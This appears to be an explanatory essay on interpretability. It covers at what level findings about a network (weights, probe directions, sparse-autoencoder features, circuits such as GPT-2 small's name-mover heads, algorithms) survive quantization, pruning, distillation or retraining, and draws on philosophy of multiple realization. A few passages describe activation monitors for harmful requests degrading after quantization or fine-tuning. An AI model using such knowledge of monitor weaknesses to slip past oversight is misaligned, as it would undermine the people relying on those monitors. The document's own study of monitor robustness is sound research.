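# At what level of description interpretability findings should be expected to hold

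## What interpretability finds, and how the models it studies are later changed

Interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a neural network by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. A neural network turns an input into lists of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, which were set during training, and repeats this over many layers until it produces an output. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input, while the weights stay the same. A finding may concern a single weight or a procedure that thousands of weights carry out together. Its level of description is how detailed its claims are, from single weights at the lowest level to input-output behaviour at the highest.

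Interpretability researchers normally study one saved copy of a model, called a checkpoint, at full precision (usually 16 or 32 bits per number). Users often get a different version. Suppose a team finds an activation pattern that appears when a model is about to refuse a harmful request, and builds a monitor on it. To save memory, the company then serves a version with every weight rounded to 4 bits, so the monitor runs on activations from a version the team never studied. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) describes this mismatch as current practice and 4-bit serving as standard.

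People who run models on their own machines are in the same position, because they usually download a conversion at 2 to 8 bits per weight. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) explains that a registry operator or a volunteer makes these conversions from the original. Patodiya tested 305 code-capable builds in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and 291 were rounded in this way. Precision can also vary when people pay for access. OpenRouter passes requests on to many hosting companies, and its documentation, *Provider Routing*, notes that these providers may serve an open model at various precisions. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), the client normally sees only the response and any metadata the provider supplies, so a provider could serve an older checkpoint or a cheaper substitute under the same name. Sometimes the official release is itself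 low precision. LMSYS (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese open model, as having 4-bit weights in its "expert" blocks from the start.

A model can keep giving good answers even when its internals have changed. Rabbi (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared image classifiers before and after rounding and found that accuracy did not reliably indicate whether the explanations of their decisions had changed. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, found that a language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, can even improve while its internal features degrade.

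### The kinds of finding, on one example

A single well-studied task can illustrate every level. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an English speaker continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, performs it. The top level describes only behaviour, and the claim at that level is that the model does the task. Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

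GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP block, which then transforms the vector at each position separately. A head "attends" to a position when it takes a large share of its input from that position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

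The lowest level of description consists of claims about weights and neurons. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP block, and its activation is one number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines this property as polysemanticity. Wang and colleagues did not analyze the inside of the MLP blocks, so their account includes no neurons, but it does include a claim about weights. Every attention head has a matrix that determines what it copies forward from the positions it attends to. Wang and colleagues passed names directly through that matrix and then through the model's output matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the top five candidates. For three heads, it was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

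A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. They can use it as a probe, to detect the concept by measuring how far an activation points that way, or as a steering vector, to change the model's behaviour by adding it to the activations. In the running example, the output matrix supplies one direction for each name. Wang and colleagues found that the more strongly those three heads attend to a name, the further they push the residual stream along that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. Claims about directions need not mention individual neurons, because a direction usually runs across all of them.

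Researchers find the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by search, without choosing the concept beforehand. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) gives the standard form. An encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry, *h* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where σ is a simple nonlinear function. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as *x̂* = *W*ₔ*h* + *b*ₔ. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁, the rebuilding error plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. In most experiments, "feature" means a dictionary entry, though Barez and colleagues use the word for any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. For the names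 task, a feature-level claim might be that a particular numbered entry becomes active on the second occurrence of a repeated name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a sparse-feature audit of GPT-2 small on this task, in which the model got 79.7% of prompts right. That is lower than 99.3%, presumably because the right name in the audit had to beat every other word and not just the other name.

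A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe produces one behaviour. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced an attention head's activation on one sentence with its activation on a sentence containing three unrelated names, then measured how far the correct name's lead fell. This is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input to test whether the output changes as predicted. They also used ablation, which removes a component's contribution. They replaced outputs with an average value because setting them to zero gave noisy results.

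Their circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and pass on its position.
- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it.
- Induction heads use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route.
- Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) bring the result to the end of the sentence and reduce the next group's attention to "John".
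- Three name mover heads, the ones with the high copying scores, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads push against the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.
- Eight backup name mover heads take over the copying when someone ablates the regular name movers.

Wang and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads transmit separate signals for the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and that the position signal matters more.

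The circuit is good but incomplete. With every other head ablated, it kept 87% of the full model's average lead for the right name. But ablating all three name movers in the full model reduced that lead by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated, and a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. A larger gap is that the circuit leaves the MLP blocks running without explaining them, even though removing all of them after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task. Any test of whether the circuit survives rounding therefore starts from an incomplete account of the original model.

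The algorithm is a level of description above the circuit and has three steps: find all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. It doesn't refer to heads, but it still yields predictions that the behaviour alone does not. If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did no harm. The researchers concede that someone with enough patience could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

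The 26 heads are the realizer of this algorithm in GPT-2 small, the lower-level arrangement that carries it out. Another network might carry out the same three steps with a different arrangement, which philosophers call multiple realization. A simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the two have matching effects under a stated mapping between them.

### What happens to the weights

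Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, which rounds them. For example, a simple 4-bit scheme stores the weights 0.70, −0.23 and 0.08 as one shared scale, 0.1, and a whole number between −7 and 7 for each weight. The whole numbers are 7, −2 and 1, which the computer reads back as 0.70, −0.20 and 0.10. If all three inputs equal 1, the weighted sum changes from 0.55 to 0.60. If the scheme allows only −1, 0 and 1, with a scale of 0.70, the weights come back as 0.70, 0 and 0, and the sum is 0.70. The error in the sum is then three times as large. Error also rises steeply in real models as the number of bits falls. On a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Varshney measured a relative weight error of 0.6% at 8 bits and 10.7% at 4 bits.

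The outcome depends on more than the number of bits, however. Practical formats round weights in blocks, each with its own scale, and the better recipes choose the scales using sample activations, so that rounding error falls where it matters less. Patodiya rebuilt several low-bit versions of one 3-billion-parameter coding model with and without this calibration. At three levels of rounding, the uncalibrated versions solved none of 164 programming tasks, while the calibrated ones solved between 76 and 113. A smaller model of the same family still worked after the same uncalibrated rounding. A claim that something "survives 3-bit quantization" is therefore incomplete unless it names the recipe and the model.

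Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole components. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so in the example it removes 0.08 first. The Wanda method, which Gupte and colleagues use, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. If the third input is usually ten times larger than the other two, the scores are 0.70, 0.23 and 0.80, and Wanda removes −0.23 first. Two pruning methods can therefore remove the same share of a network and leave different networks.

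Distillation trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher network. The student may be smaller, or it may combine several teachers. Kili Technology, a data company, describes DeepSeek-V4's final training stage as merging ten teacher models into one. Reimplementation goes further by carrying out the same task or function in a separately trained network or another architecture. The mildest case is rerunning the same training recipe with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The resulting network still has different weights throughout.

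These changes, together with one that nobody makes to save money, fall into three groups. Exact rewrites change the weights but not the input-output function. One example is swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections. Another, in a network whose neurons output zero for any negative input, is doubling everything that goes into a neuron and halving everything that comes out, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in a footnote to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Barez and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream also preserves the relevant computation, because no operation there singles out individual axes. Exact rewrites are useful as a control, because a finding that changes under one of them depended on labels or coordinates rather than on anything the network does.

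Quantization and pruning alter the existing weights. The function usually changes a little, but the parts keep their positions, so the ninth head in the ninth layer can still be inspected unless pruning has removed it. Distillation and reimplementation involve new training, and in general a head in the new network has no connection to the head with the same number in the old one. Fine-tuning falls in between because it continues training from the existing weights, which keeps the parts in position, but is not constrained to preserve the function. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) offers this lack of constraint as the reason fine-tuning disturbs probes far more than quantization does.

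A claim is implementation-invariant if it stays true when the implementation changes. Each use of the term should specify the change, because a claim may well hold after neurons are reordered but fail after 3-bit rounding.

### Why Marr's levels do not settle the question

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed an older and better-known scheme of levels for the study of vision, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain with a cash register. The computational level describes what the machine computes, which is addition. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, for instance in decimal, units first, carrying when a column passes nine. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as gears or silicon. The names task seems to fit this scheme, with choosing the right name as the computation, the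 three steps as the algorithm, and the 26 heads as the implementation.

Neurons, features and circuits do not correspond to Marr's three levels. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) places neurons, circuits and larger modules all within the implementation level, as finer and coarser descriptions of the same machinery, and treats coarseness as independent of Marr's levels. A list of 26 heads is much more abstract than a list of weights, but it identifies only where something happens, not how. The claim that four of those heads, the S-inhibition heads, transmit a *position* belongs to Marr's middle level because it concerns what the network represents.

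Even the bottom level is open to dispute. If "hardware" means the physical chip, the entire trained network is an algorithm, and rounding its weights alters that algorithm slightly. He et al. put neurons and circuits at the implementation level, which is a more useful convention for comparing networks. But you still can't tell from the word "circuit" in a paper's title how much the paper claims, and therefore which changes could make the claim false.

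### Two ways to test survival

Researchers can check an old finding on a changed model in two ways. A carry-over test applies the original tool, such as a probe or an SAE, to the changed model without adjusting the tool. A fresh-search test repeats the analysis on the changed model and looks for a counterpart of the original finding. People report success on either test as evidence that a finding "survives" or "transfers", but a finding can pass one and fail the other.

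Duan's study of activation monitors is the clearest case of a carry-over test failing where a fresh search succeeds. The monitors were linear probes for things like harmful requests and private information, trained on two open models and then frozen. After common kinds of lightweight fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of them lost at least 0.05 in AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. But when Duan trained new probes on a sample of the altered models' activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The information was still there, but the old probes' directions were slightly off. This is a failure for a company that relies on a frozen monitor, but it comes closer to confirming the scientific claim that the model encodes harmfulness along some direction.

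A new search can fail to recover earlier features even when the model has not changed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data, varying only the SAE's random seed, and matched the two dictionaries entry by entry. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of features were shared. Either dictionary would trivially pass a carry-over test, since the model had not changed, but a fresh search would appear to lose most of the features. This loss may matter less than the 30% figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur carry most of the signal that matters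 for the model's predictions, and that many unstable ones reflect a low-dimensional subspace that each SAE divides up differently.

The result of a fresh search on an altered model needs to be compared with how well two searches agree on the unaltered model. For SAE features, that agreement can be as low as 30%. For a direction computed as the difference between two groups' average activations, Varshney found that independent samples of prompts on one unchanged model gave directions with cosine similarities of 0.978 to 0.994, so a similarity of 0.98 after rounding may be only sampling noise. Carry-over tests also need a comparison, because a tool may do badly on the altered model if that model is harder to analyze, even when the feature has not moved. Gupte and colleagues trained new SAEs on their pruned models for comparison, and the original SAEs scored only slightly worse.

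## What multiple realization implies about levels, and what it does not

Many people would expect a claim about a network's algorithm to remain true after changes that falsify a claim about its attention heads. The reasoning behind this expectation comes from a dispute about minds and brains that the philosopher Hilary Putnam started in 1967. Philosophers have since objected to every step of that reasoning, and most of their objections also apply to neural networks.

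Putnam argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, so that pain, for example, is a certain physical-chemical condition of the brain. He pointed out that this condition must then occur in every creature that is in pain and in no creature that can't feel pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their brains are very different. Supporters also held that these identities were laws of nature, so the condition would have to occur in any physically possible creature in pain, including a silicon robot. And because they made the claim about every kind of mental state, a single counterexample would refute it.

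In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some mental kinds have many different physical realizers.
2. A kind with many different physical realizers is not identical with any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical with any one physical kind.

Putnam's argument is valid, but it only rules out identifying pain with the same physical state in every species. If pain were always the firing of a particular type of nerve fibre, an animal without that fibre could not be in pain. David Lewis pointed out in 1969 that pain could instead be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. He compared this to "the winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61", which are consistent if one is about this week and the other about last week. The claim about the circuit for the names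 task is restricted in the same way. It identifies the 26 heads that perform the task in GPT-2 small and doesn't predict which heads perform it in other models.

Whether mental kinds actually have many realizers is harder to settle. Figdor follows a common usage in which "multiple realizability" covers possible cases, such as extraterrestrials, and "multiple realization" covers actual ones. Philosophers of mind have few undisputed cases of multiple realization, partly because nobody can grow a human brain to a different plan. Interpretability researchers can easily train a second small network from a new seed, but they still have to decide what counts as the same kind and what counts as a different realizer. Philosophers have made more progress on that question.

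### Fodor on money

Putnam's conclusion concerns identity. Jerry Fodor argued for a stronger one, that psychology and economics have laws of their own that can't be translated into laws of physics. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) first set out what a translation would require. Suppose economics contains a law S₁ → S₂, meaning that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. Reducing it to physics requires a physical law, P₁ → P₂, and two "bridge laws" connecting the vocabularies, S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂. P₁ and P₂ must also be natural kinds of physics, which for Fodor meant, roughly, categories that appear in its laws.

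His example was Gresham's law, the old rule that bad money drives out good. Some payments involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covers them all would have to be a list:

x is a payment ↔ x is P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

Fodor denied that a list like this is a natural kind. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and a law that friction causes heat, but he did not think it was a law that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction causes carbohydrate-synthesis-or-heat.

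Every payment is still a physical event, and physics can explain how each one has its effects. Fodor thought the real point of reduction was to explain those mechanisms, and that scientists could do this without finding a physical category that matches "payment".

His account also explains why higher-level laws have exceptions when the laws of physics presumably do not. If no physical law connects one realizer on the list, P₇, to any realizer of the expected effect, payments of that form will be exceptions to the economic rule but not to any physical law. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of payment as a separate kind, but then they would have no general rule to state.

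The rule "output the name that occurs once" also has exceptions. GPT-2 small occasionally gives the wrong name a higher probability, and an explanation of those errors probably has to mention heads or weights. On Fodor's view, the rule can hold despite these exceptions, and it could also hold for a rounded copy of the model that makes a few more mistakes. But Fodor doesn't say how many exceptions would make the rule false of the copy, so anyone who says that an algorithm "survived" rounding has to choose a threshold.

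### Kim on jade

Fodor needs the higher-level kind to be fit for laws and the list of its realizers to be unfit for them. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that he can't have both. If it is a law of nature that pain occurs exactly when one of its realizers occurs, then "pain" and the list pick out the same events in every physically possible situation, and it is unclear why only pain should count as a scientific kind.

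Kim's comparison is with jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists have examined millions of jade samples and found them all green, but every sample was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. Kim calls a generalization projectible if observed cases make the next case more likely to fit. "Jade is green" is not projectible here, because the samples make the next piece more likely to be green only if it happens to be jadeite.

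Kim agreed that any kind can be described as a list, but argued that this is a problem only when the listed items might differ in ways that matter for induction. Emeralds are either African or non-African, but the two groups are alike in those ways, so the division doesn't undermine "emeralds are green". Jadeite and nephrite might not be alike in those ways, as far as anyone knew before testing nephrite.

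He then applied this to psychology. Suppose that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This regularity holds because of how human brains are wired, so it gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians, whose pain comes from a completely different mechanism. Kim supported this with the principle that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If scientists sort things by their causal powers, pains with different realizers belong to different kinds. Psychology then splits into human psychology, reptile psychology and so on, and each part reduces to the biology of its own species. Kim thought that human psychology is possible as a science only because humans happen to be physically similar.

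This is a concern for anyone who generalizes about language models. Ten transformers in which refusal lies along one direction may be like ten pieces of jadeite. They confirm the claim for transformers with similar training, but they are much weaker evidence about a network with another architecture, even one that refuses the same requests, and testing an eleventh transformer would add little to that evidence.

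Ned Block, who had long defended multiple realization, thought that Kim's challenge required real changes to the view. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Block (1996) accepted that there may be no science of all possible perception, but denied that realizers of the same kind have nothing else in common. Teacups think and talk only in Disney films, because thinking requires far more structure than a teacup has. The laws of nature limit the ways of providing that structure, and evolution, learning and deliberate design push different systems towards the same solutions within those limits. An eye, for example, has to carry light to a sensitive surface without scrambling the information, and only some materials are transparent enough for the job.

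Block therefore expected different realizers to share some properties but not others. His example of a shared property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. When an animal or a person has learned something about one stimulus, the probability of treating another stimulus the same way falls off roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Shepard found this pattern for pigeons seeing colours and for people hearing Morse code, and showed that, on a few simple assumptions, a good engineer would build it in. Block's contrasting example comes from the Second World War, when American military dentists noticed that pilots in unpressurized aircraft felt pain linked to old dental work done without local anaesthetic. This effect is an accident of how humans are built, not a product of selection, so a creature with differently realized pain would be unlikely to share it. For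 Block, being a kind is therefore relative and a matter of degree, because a category may support some sorts of generalization and not others, and may do so more or less well.

This is a better guide to networks than Fodor's view or Kim's, because training is also a selecting force. It selects for a network's outputs, mostly regardless of which neurons produce them. Two networks trained on the same task should therefore be most alike in the respects that the task and architecture tightly constrain. But it is easy to invent a convincing story about what a task requires. Block gives two plausible but opposing stories about pain. It might grab attention because that helps a creature deal with the injury, or it might be better for pain not to do so, since an animal fleeing a bear should not be thinking about its ankle. Researchers can test such stories on networks, and they often use modular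 addition (arithmetic that wraps round like a clock) to do so.

### Coarse above, fine below

The premise that one kind has many realizers depends on how finely people sort things. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, thought it seemed plausible because philosophers use a looser standard of sameness for minds than for brains. Philosophers count a human and an octopus as being in the same mental state if both are in pain, but they count small anatomical differences as different brain states. Bechtel and Mundale argued that if the same standard is used for both, whether coarse or fine, mental and neural kinds match again. They added that neuroscientists routinely study vision in monkeys to learn about vision in people, which would be odd if the two had unrelated mechanisms.

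The philosopher Mark Couch compared the eyes of primates and octopuses. Both animals see, but their eyes have different retinas, light-sensitive pigments and ways of focusing. The eyes also respond to different stimuli and have different reaction times, so anyone who describes their functions as carefully as their anatomy will find two functions. A coarser description makes them look like one function with two realizers.

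The same mistake is easy to make with quantized networks. A model and its 4-bit copy both "do the names task", though nearly all their weights differ. If that were enough for multiple realization, every rounded model would count as a case of it, and the standard would be too easy to meet. A finer description of the behaviour would include how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one on each sentence, and rounding may change that margin without changing any answer.

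Bechtel and Mundale's critics also have good points. Figdor argues that neuroscientists themselves rely on "degeneracy", the ability of structurally different elements to do the same job, because brain scans often show different areas active in different people doing the same task, and sometimes in one person on different occasions. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, add a problem that is especially serious for artificial networks. If a network performs planning and control, as the human prefrontal cortex does, we could say it shares a "brain area" with humans only if we defined brain areas purely by what they do. Mental kinds could then still be identical to neural kinds, but only because "prefrontal cortex" had become another abstract kind with many realizers.

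Systems can also be more alike at a lower level of description than at a higher one. Flies, sea slugs and mice have very different neural circuits, but John Bickle, a philosopher of neuroscience, points out that they share a chain of molecular signals involved in turning short-term memories into long-term ones. By altering a single protein in this chain, experimenters have bred animals that keep their short-term memory but cannot form long-term memories. Kenneth Aizawa replied that the proteins themselves vary between species, so even this similarity depends on how finely the proteins are described. Transformers offer a clearer case. Two of them trained from different seeds have different weights and may have different circuits, but they have exactly the same attention operation because their designers specified it. A claim about that operation can therefore hold for both networks even if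 a claim about their circuits does not.

### Corkscrews

Two realizers always differ somehow, and Lawrence Shapiro asked in a 2000 paper which differences make them count as different realizations. Nobody would say that a red corkscrew and a blue one of the same design are two ways of pulling a cork. Shapiro said the same of a steel one and an aluminium one, because both metals are rigid enough and their other chemical properties don't affect how the corkscrew works.

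Shapiro used this to build a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as central to the later debate. If two supposed realizers work by the same relevant properties, they are really one realizer, and if they work by different ones, hardly any interesting law will be true of both. He called "numbingly dull" such generalizations as that all mousetraps can catch mice and that all eyes let their owners see.

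Shapiro and Thomas Polger later turned the point into a test. Multiple realization requires two systems to perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences must help to explain how each system performs it. In one apparent case, researchers rewired ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, but worse than normal ferrets. Polger and Shapiro therefore denied that the function was the same, and concluded that the different wiring explained only a difference in vision.

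Applied to networks, the test separates changes that people tend to lump together. If rounding a model to 4 bits leaves the same heads doing the same steps with slightly different numbers, it is like remaking the steel corkscrew in aluminium, because the mechanism stays the same. If a claim about the algorithm still holds after this change, we know that it tolerates noise, but not whether it holds for a different mechanism. A retrained network that finds the repeated name with a different arrangement of parts would be a much harder test.

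The dilemma is weaker than it looks, though. Carl Gillett objected that Shapiro looks for the realized property and its realizer in the same object, while scientists usually explain a property of a whole by quite different properties of its parts. Aizawa replies more concretely that several parts may jointly produce a result, and a change in one may make up for a change in another. For example, a neuron that outputs zero for any negative input might have an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, so that an input of 1 contributes 6 to the next layer. With weights of 4 and 1.5, it still contributes 6. Changing only the incoming weight would make the contribution 12, and changing only the outgoing weight would make it 3. Unlike the colour of a corkscrew, then, each weight matters, yet both pairs of weights give exactly the same result. Simulations of biological circuits have revealed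 far less obvious combinations. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) ran millions of versions of a three-cell computer model of a rhythm-generating circuit in crustaceans, and found that very different parameters could produce similar activity.

Polger and Shapiro's test may also be too strict. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, noted that it would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which a system keeps functioning after damage to its parts. GPT-2 small's backup name mover heads are similar. They keep the right name's lead within about 5% of normal when someone ablates the regular ones. By the standard that Polger and Shapiro applied to the ferrets, a 5% loss might mean that the function had changed, which would be a strange conclusion for most purposes. It is fairer to ask whether the new parts do the job in a new way. The backup heads probably don't, because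 they copy names as the regular heads do.

In 2012 the test's inventors rejected the textbook comparison of camera eyes, like ours, with the compound eyes of insects, but their 2016 book accepts it. Because they reached opposite verdicts on the same case, what counts as a "relevant difference" clearly needs an argument each time and cannot be settled simply by examining the parts.

### Showing that a detail is irrelevant

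Kim's challenge remains for the cases that pass the test. If the realizers really differ, why should one generalization be true of them all? Robert Batterman (2000), a philosopher of physics, explains shared large-scale behaviour by showing that the differences between the realizers don't affect it. This approach doesn't require finding a hidden property that all the realizers share.

In an example from Putnam, which Block retells, a round peg 1 inch across will not go through a square hole whose diagonal is 1 inch. The sides of the hole are about 0.71 inches long, so the peg is too wide whether it is metal, wood or glass. The geometry explains why the material is irrelevant, and also shows when it becomes relevant, because the explanation assumes that the peg and board are rigid. If the peg crumbles or the board splits, only a lower-level account of the materials can explain what happened.

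Temperature is also multiply realized. In a gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, so three molecules with energies of 1, 2 and 3 units give the same temperature as three with 2 units each. Any redistribution that preserves the average preserves the temperature, which is why a physicist can ignore the individual molecules. But this correspondence holds only for gases. In a solid, temperature corresponds to a different molecular quantity, and even a vacuum, with no molecules, can have a temperature. Physicists still treat temperature as successfully reduced, with a separate reduction for each domain.

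Fodor allowed for explanations like these when he suggested that neurology itself might explain why physically different brain events have the same effect on behaviour. For some changes to a network, the explanation is as complete as it is for the peg. Reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections cannot affect the next layer, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so no experiment is needed. Rounding, by contrast, changes the terms themselves, so an argument that it is harmless has to establish how much error the mechanism can tolerate and how much a particular rounding method introduces. Without such an argument, we know only that a finding held at 4 bits on one model, not how close it came to failing.

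### Chess with coconuts

McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realization supports the ontological autonomy of higher-level kinds, but deny that it supports their methodological autonomy. A higher-level kind is ontologically autonomous if it is not identical with any lower-level kind, and methodologically autonomous if it can be studied without studying its realizers. People often conclude that they can study a higher-level kind without studying its realizers because it is independent of them. For example, they reason that if the mind is software, psychologists don't need to study the brain.

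Their example is chess. People can play it on a wooden board, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand. A piece is a pawn because of where it starts and how it moves, not because of any physical property. Someone who knows the rules and wants to study pawn strategy can therefore ignore what the pieces look like. An observer who has to work out the rules by watching is in a different position. If the eight pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, that is an excellent clue that they all move alike. A game played with coconuts might not offer this clue, but it is still good evidence in the games that do.

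Interpretability researchers have to infer a model's algorithm, and heads and weights are among their best evidence. Wang and colleagues found the three-step account of the names task by studying individual heads, although the account mentions no heads. It would be a mistake to dismiss the algorithm as a fact about those heads because of how it was found. It would also be a mistake to treat the heads as part of the algorithm. A retrained model with no name mover at the same layer and position may still run the same algorithm, just as a game played with coconuts may still be chess.

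McGrath and Russin use the distinction against both sides of the older debate. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks might merely implement the symbolic rules that psychologists already studied, in which case psychologists could ignore the networks. Bechtel and Mundale argued in the opposite direction that because neuroscience clearly does help psychology, mental states can't have many realizers. Both arguments depend on the assumption that having many realizers would make studying any one of them pointless, which the chess example shows to be false.

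The comparison with chess makes interpretability look more precise than it is. The rules of chess are fixed in advance, and changing them makes a different game. McGrath and Russin admit that the capacities cognitive scientists study are seldom so well specified. "Refusal" and "planning" aren't either. If the original finding is described vaguely enough, almost anything in the altered model will count as the same thing, so researchers have to specify the finding before they look for it again.

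### No single correct way to divide a network

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no single correct level at which a network's real parts appear and findings should be stated. In biology, the parts of a mechanism are usually mechanisms themselves. A neuron's firing is a single step in an account of a brain area, but it is also a process explained by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither account is more real, and which one a scientist needs depends on the purpose. The same is true of networks, where a way of dividing a network into parts that helps to control outputs may be of little use for detecting deception. This view is called explanatory pluralism.

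Williams and colleagues suggest that feature splitting in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may not be a defect if no set of features is uniquely true. Depending on its settings, an SAE may find one broad feature or several narrower ones in its place, and researchers tend to treat this splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the true features.

This view has some merit, but pluralism can become an excuse for accepting any decomposition. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed may disagree about most of their features. Both dictionaries may be useful ways to divide the same activations, or many of the unshared entries may be noise. Pluralism alone gives no way to distinguish these cases, and Williams and colleagues do not claim that it does. They want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and a dictionary entry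 should have to pass those tests too. Even a decomposition that passes them on the original model, and suits its purpose exactly, may still fail on a rounded version of that model.

So there is no level at which findings are safe in general, and it is more useful to ask which lower-level differences would leave a finding true than to ask only whether it is "high-level". Three claims about GPT-2 small differ in this respect. "The head with this number copies names" becomes false if someone renumbers the heads. "Three heads copy names" stays true after renumbering, but would be false of a network that spreads the copying over ten. "The model finds the names, removes the repeated one and outputs the other" could be true of a network with no attention heads at all, provided that it goes through those steps and does not just reach the same answer. To check that, researchers need an exact account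 of when two different systems go through the same steps, which causal abstraction is meant to provide.

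## When two networks count as sharing a mechanism

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still work differently. Suppose two networks each take three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and return their sum. One computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, while the other computes *b* + *c* and then adds *a*. The total is the same either way, so no comparison of inputs and outputs could tell the networks apart.

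An interchange intervention distinguishes the left-first adder from the right-first adder. Both networks output 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3). The intervention runs each network on a donor input, (4, 5, 7), saves its intermediate sum, and uses that to replace the intermediate sum in the base run. In the left-first adder, the donor sum is 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the base's 3 gives 12. In the right-first adder, it is 5 + 7 = 12, and adding the base's 1 gives 13.

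Some donors do not distinguish the two adders. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its method with a similar adder and the donor (4, 5, 6), which gives 12 for both orders of adding. If the donor's numbers are *a*′, *b*′ and *c*′, the left-first adder outputs *a*′ + *b*′ + *c* and the right-first adder outputs *a* + *b*′ + *c*′. These are equal whenever *a*′ − *a* = *c*′ − *c*, which happens 6.7% of the time for random digits from 0 to 9. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence, and a serious test needs many swaps.

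*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests the order in which GPT-2 small adds three numbers between 1 and 10. One candidate algorithm adds all three at once, and each of the others adds a different pair first. The paper scores these candidates layer by layer.

### An axiom that mechanisms cannot obey

Some researchers have held that an explanation of a network should depend only on its outputs, and they had good reasons in the case of attribution methods. These methods divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image, relative to a neutral baseline such as a black image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed that every attribution method should satisfy several rules, including implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any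 two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. They reasoned that assigning credit for an output to the inputs does not involve the network's internal wiring. Training can also arrive at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and they thought the explanation should not depend on which set it reaches.

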